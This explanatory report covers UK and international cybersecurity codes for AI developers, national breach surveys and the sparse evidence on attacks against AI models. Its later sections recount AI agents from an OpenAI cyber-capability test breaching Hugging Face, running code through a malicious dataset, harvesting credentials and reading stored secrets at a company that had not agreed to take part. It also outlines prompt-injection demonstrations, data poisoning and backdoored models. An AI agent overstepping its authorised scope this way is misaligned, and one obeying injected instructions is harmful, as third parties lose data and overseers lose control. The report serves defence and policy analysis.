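# Cybersecurity requirements for AI developers: protection against hacking, tampering and sabotage

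## What are AI developers asked to protect, and from what?

Cybersecurity requirements for AI developers are the measures that governments and standards bodies expect the makers of AI models to take so that attackers cannot steal, alter or disable what they build. They may be advice, voluntary codes, technical standards or law. On 15 May 2024 the UK's technology minister, Saqib Bhatti, announced two draft codes of practice, one for AI and one for software in general. The UK government wrote in the press notice for his speech, *Developers given new tools to boost cyber security in AI models*, that both codes set requirements for developers to "make their products resilient against tampering, hacking, and sabotage". The technology trade association techUK used the phrase to describe only the software code in its summary, *Government invites views on interventions to secure Artificial Intelligence*.

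The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drafted the AI code to address attacks on AI systems. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the consultation that opened on the day of the speech, set aside wider questions of AI safety and the cyber risks that AI itself creates. Most of the duties fall on Developers and System Operators, and one company can be both. A Developer creates or adapts an AI model or system, so a firm that retrains somebody else's model counts as one. A System Operator deploys a model or system within its own infrastructure.

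### Hacking, tampering and sabotage

The final text, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), or UK AI code for short, does not define the announcement's three words, "hacking", "tampering" and "sabotage", or use them in its thirteen principles or glossary. The nearest equivalent is a provision (a numbered requirement or recommendation) under which developers and operators must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure.

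The words therefore need working definitions:

- Hacking is gaining access to a system, or to the data and models on it, without permission.
- Tampering is unauthorised change to a model, its data, its code or its instructions.
- Sabotage is deliberate action to make a system fail or misbehave, by an outsider or an insider.

A single attack can involve hacking, tampering and sabotage. Breaking into a training server is hacking, and altering the training data is tampering. If the aim is to make the finished model fail, the whole operation is sabotage. Security specialists usually classify attacks by what they damage: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has changed anything without authorisation) or availability (the system works when people need it). Tampering damages integrity, sabotage may damage integrity or availability, and hacking can lead to damage of any of the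 three kinds.

The announcement's terms do appear in documents related to the code. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in *Guidelines for secure AI system development* that attackers may "tamper with models, data or prompts". DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), written by Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, covers sabotage of models and data by employees with privileged access. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT commissioned to accompany the code, lists "Model Tampering" among the common threats.

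### What an attacker may want to reach

Six kinds of asset matter most.

- Training data is the material from which a model learns. It may include confidential records. It also determines how the model behaves, so a change to the data can become a change to the model.
- Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which DSIT compares to adjustable dials. Whoever holds a copy can run the model or alter it.
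- Code includes the developer's own programs and the libraries they borrow. The NCSC advises developers to treat imported models and weight files as untrusted code, because loading one could let an attacker run commands on the machine.
- System prompts are standing instructions that shape a model's tone, rules or role. They can contain confidential information, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct them from the model's answers.
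- Application programming interfaces (APIs) are the connections through which other software sends a model queries and receives its answers. A commercial API has to be open to customers, and an attacker can be a customer.
- Computing infrastructure means the servers, cloud accounts and training pipelines. A break-in here may expose everything else on the list.

The NCSC also counts logs, documentation and internal assessments as assets. The assessments deserve more attention than they tend to get, because an attacker could use a developer's record of unsafe capabilities and failure modes to find weaknesses to exploit.

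### One model from design to disposal

One of Sotiropoulos's scenarios is a mid-size software company that takes an openly available classification model, trains it further on additional data and hosts it as a service for spotting fraudulent payments. The DSIT assessors' phase-by-phase list of weaknesses shows what could go wrong for such a company.

During design, the company gathers payment records and labels each one honest or fraudulent. If the storage is poorly protected, an intruder can copy the records. An intruder who can edit the labels can do damage that is harder to notice. If enough fraudulent payments are labeled "honest", the model will learn to let that kind of fraud through. Losing or corrupting the database could also halt the project, even though there is no live service to disable at this stage.

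During development, the company imports the base model and trains it. The imported file may already contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, and the company may have no simple way to detect it. Researchers at Mithril Security demonstrated the wider supply-chain problem in July 2023 by uploading a manipulated language model to the public model library Hugging Face. Weak access controls on the training machines could also let an intruder copy or change the unfinished weights, or disrupt the training.

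Once a model is deployed, attackers can target it without breaking in. An outsider may be able to build a functional copy by sending many queries and studying the answers. A badly configured cloud account could expose the original model. In an evasion attack, which leaves the model unchanged, a fraudster can adjust the details of a payment until it gets past the model. Anyone able to flood the API with requests can also make the service unavailable to everyone else.

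Fraud patterns change and the model's accuracy declines, so maintenance includes retraining it on newer records. Each round of retraining gives attackers another chance to plant bad records. Late security patches leave known vulnerabilities open. Staff with legitimate access can steal or damage the model, and if the logs are sparse, the company may not find out for some time.

The assessment ends there, as did the draft code of May 2024, which had twelve principles. The UK government added a thirteenth, on disposal, to the final version. When the company retires its fraud model, it must securely delete the applicable data and configuration details, because an old disk holding the weights and payment records would still be worth stealing. NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* also includes an end-of-life stage, where it advises minimising what an adversary can learn.

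Much of this is ordinary software security. The DSIT assessors list 32 weaknesses across the four phases and tag 11 as specific to AI, 6 as software faults and 15 as both. The tags are rough. Insider threats, for example, are tagged as specific to AI, though any employer can face them. The assessors declined to rank the weaknesses because they found no literature to base a ranking on. The list is good evidence of where an AI system can be attacked, but the assessors found few real-world cases, so it is poor evidence of how often attacks happen.

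### Attacks that ordinary software does not face

Unlike ordinary software, which follows rules written by a programmer, a machine-learning model derives its rules from data. This exposes it to attacks that passwords and firewalls do not stop.

Data poisoning means planting malicious material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker may not need access to the developer's systems. Many developers train on text and images from public websites, and anyone who controls one of those websites can change what developers collect from it. Attackers can also poison user feedback if the developer trains on it. The UK government accepts in the code that poisoning is likely to be discovered after training, "if at all". Developers must therefore document where their public training data came from, so that they can later check whether a reported attack affected it.

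Indirect prompt injection works on a finished model. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions that make the model do something its developer did not intend. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in a web page, email or document for an AI system to read. Both forms exploit how language models handle text. According to The Record, the NCSC had warned that research suggested a language model "inherently cannot distinguish between an instruction and data" that comes with it. Databases once had a similar problem with commands typed into web forms, but programmers can keep commands and data separate in a database.

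Two cases from 2023 in the DSIT assessment show the consequences. Kai Greshake of Saarland University and his colleagues showed that a malicious web page could turn Microsoft's Bing Chat into a tool for extracting personal data if the user chatted while the page was open, even without asking about it. The security researchers Embrace The Red used a malicious website and ChatGPT's plugins to take over a session and steal the conversation history. Both were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that the attack works but provide little evidence of how many criminals have used it.

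Model inversion and membership inference are attacks on privacy. In model inversion, the attacker studies a model's outputs to infer sensitive information about its training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training set. Models often respond more confidently to examples they were trained on, and the attacker looks for that difference. If a model was trained on the records of an addiction clinic's patients, finding out that someone's record was in the set reveals that they were a patient there. The UK government names both attacks, along with data poisoning, as threats that developers should consider.

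A paying customer who copies a model through its API, or extracts training data from its answers, may never have entered a system without permission, so these attacks don't fit neatly within the everyday meaning of hacking. The NCSC addresses this by distinguishing direct access, where the attacker obtains the weights, from indirect access, where the attacker queries the model through an application. It expects developers to guard against both.

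Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* summarises a later NCSC paper that describes seven classes of attack, including training data poisoning, manipulation of model files and attacks on the hardware that runs a model. The NCSC says that standard security controls remain the foundation, but that weaknesses specific to machine learning often need dedicated countermeasures that are not yet mature or widely deployed. Developers therefore have to manage some risks they cannot yet remove.

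### Guidance, codes, standards and laws

Four kinds of instrument tell developers what to do about all this, and they differ in what happens to a developer who ignores them.

The NCSC guidelines describe good practice, and organisations are free to decide which parts fit their circumstances. The UK AI code is also voluntary, but it is more exact. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and it indicates who is primarily responsible for each principle. The requirements bind only those who have chosen to follow the code, and no regulator penalises a developer for declining.

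Companies, governments and other experts agree on the text of a technical standard by consensus through a standards body. Outside parties can then check a product against the standard, which is called conformity assessment. Sotiropoulos left assessment methods out of his guide, reasoning that standards bodies have their own process for writing them. Standards are usually voluntary, but a customer can require one in a contract and a legislator can attach legal effects to it. In the EU, following a harmonised standard (one cited in the Official Journal) gives a presumption of compliance with the law it supports.

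Binding law applies whether or not the developer agrees, and an authority can enforce it. The EU's AI Act is the main example for AI. A voluntary code can also become law. The UK published a voluntary code for internet-connected consumer devices in 2018 and later based the mandatory security requirements of the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act on it. For AI, DSIT considered regulation in 2024 but chose to start with a voluntary code and a global standard, saying it needed to understand the evidence more fully and build international agreement.

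### The main documents since November 2023

- In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA published their guidelines, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed.
- In April 2024 CISA and partner agencies issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which Sotiropoulos lists among the references for the UK AI code.
- On 15 May 2024 DSIT published the draft code and invited comments until 9 August.
- In 2024 the EU also adopted the AI Act, as Regulation 2024/1689.
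- In October 2024 Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published guidelines on securing AI systems, with a companion guide.
- On 31 January 2025 the UK government published the final UK AI code, and DSIT (2025) announced that it would submit the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI).
- In March the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a new edition of its catalogue of attacks and countermeasures, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).
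- During 2025 ETSI turned the UK text into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and the European standard EN 304 223 followed.
- In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code through which providers of general-purpose AI models can show that they meet the AI Act.
- On 16 October the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) released guidance on risks in the AI supply chain.
- By May 2026 the NCSC had published the paper on seven classes of attack that Digital Watch summarises.
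- In Ireland's NCSC's *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), the Irish agency told public bodies to set policies for AI use, including tools already in informal use, and to identify their key assets at risk.

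## What do national breach surveys show?

When ministers announced the draft UK AI code in May 2024, they cited figures about organisations in general. According to the Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2024, 50% of UK businesses and 32% of charities had experienced a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. The most common type was phishing, in which attackers deceive staff with fraudulent emails or websites. DSIT and the Home Office commission the survey every year, mainly to inform government policy.

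DSIT has since published two more editions. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) uses interviews from late 2024, and the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) uses interviews from a year later.

| Edition | Fieldwork | Businesses interviewed | Businesses reporting a breach or attack | Charities interviewed | Charities reporting a breach or attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
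| 2024 | September 2023 to January 2024 | 2,000 | 50% | 1,004 | 32% |
| 2025 | August to December 2024 | 2,179 | 43% | 1,081 | 30% |
| 2025/26 | August to December 2025 | 2,112 | 43% | 1,085 | 28% |

The fall among businesses between the 2024 and 2025 editions was statistically significant, and DSIT attributes it to firms with fewer than 50 employees. Comparisons with editions before 2024 are unreliable because the wording of the main question changed that year.

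Larger businesses are more likely to report a breach or attack. In 2025/26, 42% of businesses with fewer than ten employees reported one, compared with 69% of those with 250 or more. DSIT suspects that small firms have weaker monitoring and miss more attacks, so part of the gap may reflect better detection at larger firms.

### What counts as a breach or attack

Interviewers read out a list of events and ask whether any of them happened in the past twelve months, "even if they ended up having no impact on you". The list covers:

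- ransomware (software that locks or steals files until the victim pays) and other malicious software
- attacks that try to slow or take down a website or online service
- hacking, or attempted hacking, of online bank accounts
- impersonation of the organisation or its staff
- phishing, even if nobody engaged with the email or website
- unauthorised access to files or networks, including accidental access by staff
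- eavesdropping on video calls or instant messages
- takeovers, or attempted takeovers, of websites, email or social media accounts
- any other type of breach or attack.

The 43% therefore includes both firms where one employee received a fraudulent email and deleted it and firms that lost their files to ransomware. The first kind of case is far more common. In 2025/26, 38% of all businesses reported phishing, 12% reported impersonation and 1% reported ransomware. Of the affected businesses, 51% had experienced only phishing, so roughly 21% of all businesses (49% of the 43%) had experienced any other kind of breach or attack.

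DSIT also publishes a stricter estimate that counts only cyber crime. It leaves out accidental breaches and attacks that software stopped, and it includes phishing only if an employee engaged with the message or the attacker had tailored it to the organisation. By this definition, 19% of businesses and 14% of charities were victims in 2025/26. Without phishing, the figures drop to 3% and 2%.

The same interviews produce figures of 43%, 19% or 3% for businesses, depending on the definition. The 43% figure is a reasonable measure of how many firms notice an attempted attack, but a poor measure of harm. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive incident at £0, although the costliest 5% of cases each cost £4,000 or more.

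### How the survey reaches organisations

The research company Ipsos ran the fieldwork for the latest edition, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, from 11 August to 12 December 2025. According to the survey's technical report, Ipsos drew businesses at random from Market Location, a commercial database, and charities from the registers of the UK's charity regulators. Interviewers asked for the senior person with most responsibility for cyber security. They called each organisation at least seven times unless they first got an interview, a refusal or proof that it was ineligible. Nearly all the interviews were by telephone. The survey excluded sole traders, businesses with no IT or online presence, and public bodies outside education.

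Firms with fewer than ten employees make up 81% of UK businesses with staff, so a simple random sample would contain hardly any large companies. Ipsos therefore approached more of the larger firms and corrected for this by weighting, which gives some answers more influence than others. Large businesses supplied 7% of the interviews but count for only 1% of the weighted results.

The response rate among businesses Ipsos approached was 7%, or 13% after adjusting for unusable and ineligible contacts, compared with an adjusted 27% in the 2020 edition. DSIT expects this to have a negligible effect on reliability. It cites research in which response rates often predicted bias poorly, but most of that research concerned consumer surveys. DSIT also accepts that firms that have had a serious incident may be less willing to take part, which would lower the survey's figures, though it has no direct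 evidence of this.

### Working out a margin of error

A sample gives only an estimate of what a survey of every business would have found. The margin of error expresses how far the two might differ by chance. At the usual 95% confidence level, the formula for a percentage is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share who gave the answer and n is the sample size. For the 43% of businesses, p is 0.43. The right value for n is smaller than 2,112, because weighting makes a sample less precise. DSIT puts the effective sample size at 1,376. The calculation then runs as follows:

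1. Multiply 0.43 by 0.57, which gives 0.2451.
2. Divide by 1,376, which gives about 0.000178.
3. Take the square root, which gives about 0.0133.
4. Multiply by 1.96, which gives about 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points.

The plausible range is therefore about 40.4% to 45.6%. DSIT multiplies its estimate by the UK's 1,417,730 businesses with employees to get 612,000 affected businesses. With the margin of error, that total could be anywhere from about 575,000 to 649,000.

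Both years' estimates are uncertain, so the margin of error on the change between them is larger than either year's margin. If the earlier business sample was about as precise as the latest one, the margin on the change is √(2.6² + 2.6²), or 3.7 points. The seven-point fall among businesses, from 50% to 43%, is well outside that margin. For charities, each year's margin is about 3.2 points and the margin on the change is about 4.5, so the four-point drop from 32% to 28% could be chance.

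Readers have had to look for these margins. The UK's statistics regulator examined the survey for the first time in the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026). It judged the statistics clear and insightful overall, but found the presentation of uncertainty too complex for users to follow. The regulator made three recommendations to DSIT:

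- state the margin of error plainly where appropriate
- show the total population of each group next to the sample size and the margin
- look for ways to shorten the main bulletin.

The review came out on 20 March 2026, about six weeks before the latest edition of the survey, and DSIT said it would mostly consider the changes for the following year. The summary therefore gives the 43% figure without a margin of error. The Office for Statistics Regulation will meet DSIT by December 2026 to discuss progress.

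Even a clearly stated margin of error would account only for random sampling error, not for attacks that nobody noticed or firms that refused to take part because they had been attacked.

### AI use and precautions in 2025/26

The latest edition was the first to include a section on AI. Among businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them, 6% were actively considering it and 45% thought AI was not relevant to them. Adoption was higher among large businesses, at 45%. The question covered tools that firms were developing themselves as well as products such as ChatGPT, but the published answers do not separate the two.

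Of the 31% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% said they had specific cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks from using it. That is about 7% of all businesses. A further 38% said they might introduce such measures within a year, and 31% had no plans to. Among charities that were using, adopting or considering AI, 27% had measures in place.

The 24% is hard to interpret as a measure of neglect, because some of the firms in the group had no AI to protect yet. The share among firms that had already adopted AI could be higher, but no more than about 35%, even if every business with such measures were an adopter.

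The survey also measured awareness of government codes. When interviewers read out a list of schemes, 22% of businesses said they had heard of the Software code, which the government had published only in May 2025, and 17% said they had heard of Cyber Essentials, a much older certification scheme. Some respondents may have said yes only because a name sounded plausible. The list did not include the UK AI code, so the survey did not measure awareness of it.

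A few organisations told interviewers they were holding back on AI until the rules were firmer, and one large travel business wanted the government to set a standard framework. DSIT warns that its 44 in-depth interviews are not statistically representative, so these remarks cannot show how common such views are.

### The survey of 350 businesses

The government also had DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) when it drafted the UK AI code. For this survey, IFF Research interviewed 350 UK businesses that were using AI or planning to, by telephone, in January and February 2024. The businesses came in equal numbers from seven groups of industries, which the researchers chose because AI uptake was likely to be high there or because a security failure could do the most damage to society.

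Of the 350 businesses, 239 were already using AI. Among these, 47% had no cyber security practices specifically for AI and 13% were unsure whether they had any, which leaves about 40% that had some. Among the 111 businesses still planning to use AI, 25% said they would have no such practices once the technology was running, and another 25% were unsure.

Businesses without AI-specific practices could still have general security measures. Of all businesses surveyed, 72% had a formal policy on cyber security risks and 59% had carried out a risk assessment in the past year. A firm whose staff use a chatbot to tidy letters may reasonably rely on its general policy. Among the businesses with no AI-specific practices, or no intention of having them, 14% said they did not use AI for anything sensitive. Another 14% had not considered the matter or did not know enough about it.

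These figures are easily quoted out of context. In a later summary of its work, IFF Research (2025) gave the second 14% as the share of "businesses" that had not considered cyber security for AI, without saying that it covered only firms that lacked specific practices. The company also reported that its findings had informed the final UK AI code.

DSIT also asked respondents whether they expected AI companies to build specific security requirements or features into their models and systems. Of those asked, 39% said no and 33% were unsure. Buyers may not care about security, but they could equally take it for granted or lack the knowledge to name a feature. The question does not distinguish between these explanations, and a policymaker would respond to each differently.

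The results describe only the businesses that took part, not UK businesses as a whole. IFF Research called 10,924 businesses and completed interviews with 3% of them, although many of the rest were ineligible because they had no interest in AI. The sample deliberately over-represented medium and large firms. The technical report for the *AI cyber security survey* explains that the results were not weighted to correct for this because, with so few interviews, the weights would have been too large to be useful. Even a random sample of 239 firms would have a margin of error of about six percentage points on the 47% figure.

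The figures of 40% for 2024 and 24% for 2025/26 are not evidence of a decline, because the first comes from an unweighted group of current AI users in selected industries, while the second comes from a weighted national sample that includes firms only thinking about AI.

The survey is much better evidence about how organisations use AI than about how developers protect their models, because most of the 350 firms were customers. Buying ready-made software was the most common way to adopt every type of AI, and ChatGPT was the most widely used product. About a fifth of the 94 firms using machine learning, or around 20, had developed it in-house.

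### From breach figures to duties for AI developers

The government has continued to connect general breach figures with AI. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* cites the 43% figure from the 2025 edition as a sign that organisations urgently need strong security as they adopt AI and other digital technologies. The figure covers breaches in general, so its connection to AI is looser than this suggests.

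The breach survey has no questions about attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning training data, copying model weights or hiding instructions in a document for a model to read. A developer who discovered poisoned data would probably have to report it as an "other" type of attack, a category that 2% of businesses chose. If an intruder had broken in to alter the data, the developer might report unauthorised access by outsiders (1%). Neither figure can be broken down to show whether a model was involved. Even if the survey included a question about data poisoning, many victims would not know that they had anything to report.

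The survey is also unlikely to include enough AI developers to give a separate figure for them. It covers about one in 670 businesses with employees, though a higher proportion of large firms. The closest published category is information and communication, where 63% of businesses reported a breach or attack in 2025/26. That category includes broadcasters, publishers and telephone companies as well as software firms. The figure comes from only 81 interviews, so its margin of error is at least ten percentage points either way.

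The rate fell from 50% to 43% a year later, but it mostly reflects fraudulent emails, so neither figure is a reason to regulate the security of AI models more or less strictly.

The breach survey is still good evidence for the ordinary parts of a security code, such as login controls and staff training. AI developers have staff, passwords and email accounts like other organisations, and attackers target a large share of them all. At the company with the fraud-detection model, an employee who types a password into a fake login page could give attackers access to the payment records, the training machines and the weights. Evidence on attacks against the models themselves has to come from records of actual incidents.

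The findings on buyers may matter more for AI policy than the headline finding. In 2025/26, 22% of businesses said cyber security played a large role when they bought software. Another 38% said it was not a major concern because they bought from established companies and felt protected. Only 15% had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. Customers who do not check a supplier's security depend on the supplier to get it right, and one weak supplier can expose many of them, as the 2023 attack on the file-transfer product MOVEit did. This is a reason to place duties on the companies that make software and AI, because one improvement by a supplier protects all its customers.

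DSIT made a similar case in its call for views. It favours security "by design", which makes those who develop a technology responsible for its security. It reasoned that millions of people and organisations already use AI, so continued rapid adoption without security would spread vulnerabilities widely. This would harm users and their data, and might harm national security if services that rely on AI were compromised or became unavailable. The argument does not depend on the breach rate, and the surveys support only the part about adoption.

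DSIT wanted the code to help AI developers stand out from competitors by showing their commitment to security. This works only if customers look for security when they choose a product, but in the government's own survey of 350 businesses, 72% of respondents either expected no particular security features from AI companies or were unsure whether they did.

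## How often are AI models and their developers attacked?

There is no reliable figure for how often attackers target AI models or the companies that build them. Two of the studies that DSIT commissioned before drafting the UK AI code come closest, but both deal mainly with what attackers could do. The risk assessment by Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University includes 22 examples of attacks on AI. A team at Queen's University Belfast mapped 415 publications on the security of AI. More incidents have come to light since, including a breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, but these are individual cases.

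### The 22 examples in the risk assessment

The DSIT assessors carried out two literature reviews, one of academic papers and one of government and industry reports. They followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for searching, screening and summarising publications, and read only sources in English, with a cutoff of 10 February 2024. Earlier studies had described individual attacks but made little attempt to map them, so the assessors compiled their own list.

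The assessment's summary mentions 23 case studies. The list itself has 22, which is the number DSIT gave in its call for views, where it acknowledged that only a few were real-life incidents. Researchers and security testers were behind 17 of them. That leaves five:

| Target | Date | Attacker | What happened | Loss recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter | March 2016 | Users of the forum 4chan | They bombarded Tay with abuse, which it learned to repeat | Microsoft withdrew Tay within 24 hours |
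| A Shanghai tax office's face recognition service | From 2018 | Two people | They defeated the live face check and issued false invoices | $77 million |
| VirusTotal, a service for sharing virus samples | 2020 | Unknown | Somebody submitted many altered copies of one ransomware file | None given |
| ID.me, an identity-checking service | October 2020 to December 2021 | One person | He used wigs and fake driving licences to claim other people's benefits | At least $3.4 million |
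| PyTorch-nightly, a pre-release software library | December 2022 | Unknown | Somebody published a malicious package under the name of a genuine component | Confidential data from users' computers |

The two largest losses came from frauds against public bodies that relied on face checks. These frauds are good evidence that criminals will deceive an AI system for money, but they provide little information about break-ins at AI companies. Only the PyTorch incident was an attack on software that AI developers use to build models. None of the 22 examples describes an intruder taking model weights from a developer's servers.

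About half of the 17 demonstrations were attempts to get a file, message or image past a classifier, often one made by a security company. Others exposed weaknesses in live services. In January 2023 Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp used prompt injection against MathGPT, a public application that turned maths questions into computer code and ran it. He obtained the application's API key and could have crashed the program or used up its budget for queries. The teams responsible changed the key and began filtering certain prompts. In April 2020 researchers at the security firm spiderSilk found that anyone could create an account on the private code repository of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The repository contained keys to cloud storage holding 70,000 video samples.

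In 2019, researchers at Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 language model from published information and open-source material before OpenAI had released the full version. This example is hardly an attack, since they took nothing from OpenAI's systems, and a stricter list might have left it out.

The assessors hoped interviews would make up for the shortage of real cases. Seven of the 17 organisations they invited took part, and only one, a large bank, had deployed its own AI system. None of the clients they interviewed had a plan for responding to an AI security incident. The bank presumed its existing tools against data loss would flag a serious breach but had never tested this. Organisations at that stage could describe their worries about AI but had little experience of attacks on it.

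### The 415 publications in the Belfast mapping

*Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues, was larger in scale. They searched two academic databases for papers published in English from 2013 to 2023, kept those from leading conferences and journals, and used Google to find reports and standards. From about 18,000 publications, they selected 415 for analysis: 323 academic papers, 31 industry reports and white papers, 41 documents from standards bodies and 20 from governments.

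DSIT stressed in its call for views that industry had created only 28% of the 415 documents, or about 116. These were 31 industry reports and about 84 academic papers (26% of the 323) that companies contributed to. Most of those papers had co-authors at universities, so the 28% overstates how much companies publish on their own.

The figure measures who writes about AI security, so it only indirectly reflects how often attacks happen. Companies hold the logs that would show an attack on a working model, and university researchers usually don't have them. The Belfast team found that almost no company had publicly reported attacks on AI models or systems in use. The few exceptions included tests by Meta's own red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and an attack by researchers on the live version of ChatGPT.

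Academic experiments often give the attacker advantages that an outsider with a customer account would not have. In 60% of the papers the attack was "white-box", meaning the attacker knew the model's full design and parameters. A quarter of the papers assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with training. Most of the research also concerned image recognition, because attacks on images are easy to generate, so the results may not apply to other kinds of AI. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found no evaluation of a defence under real conditions, and warned that public sources may not reflect how often attacks happen.

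Government-commissioned reviews have since covered more of the literature. According to Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*, a team there used data-driven techniques to identify more than 9,100 sources published since 2020, and listed data integrity among the areas that need more work. For DCMS's *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI*, the University of Greenwich screened 14,561 academic records and found 43 that met its criteria. These reviews count publications, so they do not measure how often attacks happen.

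### Demonstrated attacks and attacks in use

Among the 22 examples, three kinds of attack had already caused trouble outside research: fraudsters had fooled face checks, internet users had corrupted a chatbot that learned from its conversations, and an unknown attacker had slipped a malicious package into a developer's software supply chain. The examples of prompt injection, planted backdoors and copied models were all demonstrations.

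That was the position in February 2024, when ChatGPT had been public for little more than a year and few businesses had connected language models to anything valuable. In April 2025, Brauchler (2025) wrote in *Navigating AI Risks* that many of the threats were still theoretical: "we know it's possible, even if we haven't seen it in the wild yet". He works for the security company NCC Group, which has no commercial reason to play threats down.

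A demonstrated attack can justify a security requirement before any criminal uses it. Researchers at Mithril Security uploaded a manipulated model to Hugging Face, showing that a public library could distribute one, and developers can start checking downloaded models on that evidence. Criminals may never use this method, since someone who can log in with a stolen password may not need anything more elaborate.

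### Incidents affecting developers and platforms

**Compromised software.** The PyTorch incident is the clearest case of an attack through third-party code. PyTorch is a library for building machine-learning models. Developers install it with the tool pip, which also fetches the other components it needs. For five days in December 2022, pip could fetch a malicious package from a public index because the package had the same name as one of those components. The package exposed confidential data on the Linux computers that installed it. PyTorch announced the problem on 30 December and removed and renamed the component. The DSIT assessors do not record how PyTorch discovered the problem or how many computers were affected. Supply-chain requirements apply to this kind of attack, particularly checks that each component comes from the expected source.

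**Breaches of a hosting platform.** Hugging Face has disclosed two breaches in about two years. In the first, reported by Gülen (2024) in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*, the company's own team detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for sharing AI applications. The company suspected the intruder had reached some of the "secrets" stored there, such as access tokens. It revoked some tokens and notified the people affected. According to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*, it did not say how many people might be affected.

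More is known about the second breach. Hugging Face reported on 16 July, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its dataset-processing machines. The intruder then collected credentials and spread through several internal groups of linked servers over a weekend. Hugging Face discovered the breach when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several warning signs. Its staff then used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. They had to run an openly available model on their own servers because the safeguards on commercial models blocked requests that contained real attack commands.

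The intruder was a system of AI agents. In *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Axios described the case as apparently one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. Hugging Face did not know at first which model was involved. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents came from an OpenAI test of cyber capability, and that OpenAI concluded they were looking for solutions to the test. The breach is hard to classify because it began as an evaluation but did real damage to a company that had not agreed to take part.

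Dubach also summarises what Hugging Face had established by the end of July:

- The agents reached five customer datasets, an internal database, service credentials and a small set of source-code repositories.
- They read one stored secret that contained 136 keys.
- They obtained permission to make changes, but the company found no unauthorised change in any software it released.
- The company's controls refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys.

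The demonstrated harm was therefore mainly a loss of confidentiality, plus the work of rebuilding servers and replacing credentials. Hugging Face also found no tampering with public models. Dubach warns against reading too much into such findings, because a lack of bulk copying in the logs that investigators reviewed does not prove that nothing left the company.

Developers can defend against this kind of intrusion by treating incoming data as untrusted, restricting what each machine's credentials can access, and monitoring their systems, which is how Hugging Face caught the intrusion. Most of these are ordinary security measures. The entry point was more specific to AI, because a platform for sharing datasets has to accept and process files from strangers.

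**Copying a model.** The best-documented case among the 22 examples is a 2020 demonstration by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They sent queries to the public versions of Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran Translate and used the answers to build a model of nearly the same quality. They then used their copy to find inputs that made the Google and Systran services produce wrong or profane translations. They showed that outsiders could reproduce a commercial product's function, but not that any of the companies had lost money. The relevant safeguards are query limits and monitoring for unusual use. The researchers announced the copying themselves, but a commercial rival would have no reason to, and its queries might look much like those of a busy customer.

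**Insiders.** None of the 22 examples involves an employee, although the same assessment lists insider threats among its weaknesses. The lack of examples is weak evidence that insiders are harmless, because employers can investigate staff privately and an employee who copies files through an authorised account may not set off any alarm. The requirements that apply to insiders are to limit who can access the weights and to log who does.

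### Why there is no attack rate

To calculate a rate, a researcher would need three numbers:

rate = number of attacks ÷ (number of targets × length of time)

Of the figures needed to calculate an attack rate, only the length of time is easy to establish. Nobody has counted the targets, and it isn't obvious what counts as one. Hugging Face could be a single target, or each model it hosts could be a separate one. A bank that adapts an open model for its own use counts as a Developer under the UK AI code, but it may not appear on any list of AI companies.

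The number of attacks is no easier to estimate, because an incident enters the public record only if the victim notices it and somebody discloses it. Five recorded incidents could mean 50 attacks, if victims noticed half of them and disclosed a fifth of those, or 1,000 attacks, if victims noticed 5% and disclosed a tenth of those. These figures are invented, but the published evidence doesn't rule out either set.

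Victims' disclosures may also be incomplete or change later, so a database entry can depend on when it was written. In its first notice about the July breach, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data. Its 27 July account included the five customer datasets, which it described as answers to the test's challenges. On 30 July it softened this to files with an apparent connection to those challenges. The security company Elastic's summary uses the earlier, stronger description.

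Differences in openness also distort comparisons, because a company that publishes its breaches, as Hugging Face did with unusual openness, will look less secure than a competitor that keeps quiet. Legal duties to report AI incidents could eventually correct for this, but they are too recent to have produced figures that can be compared over time.

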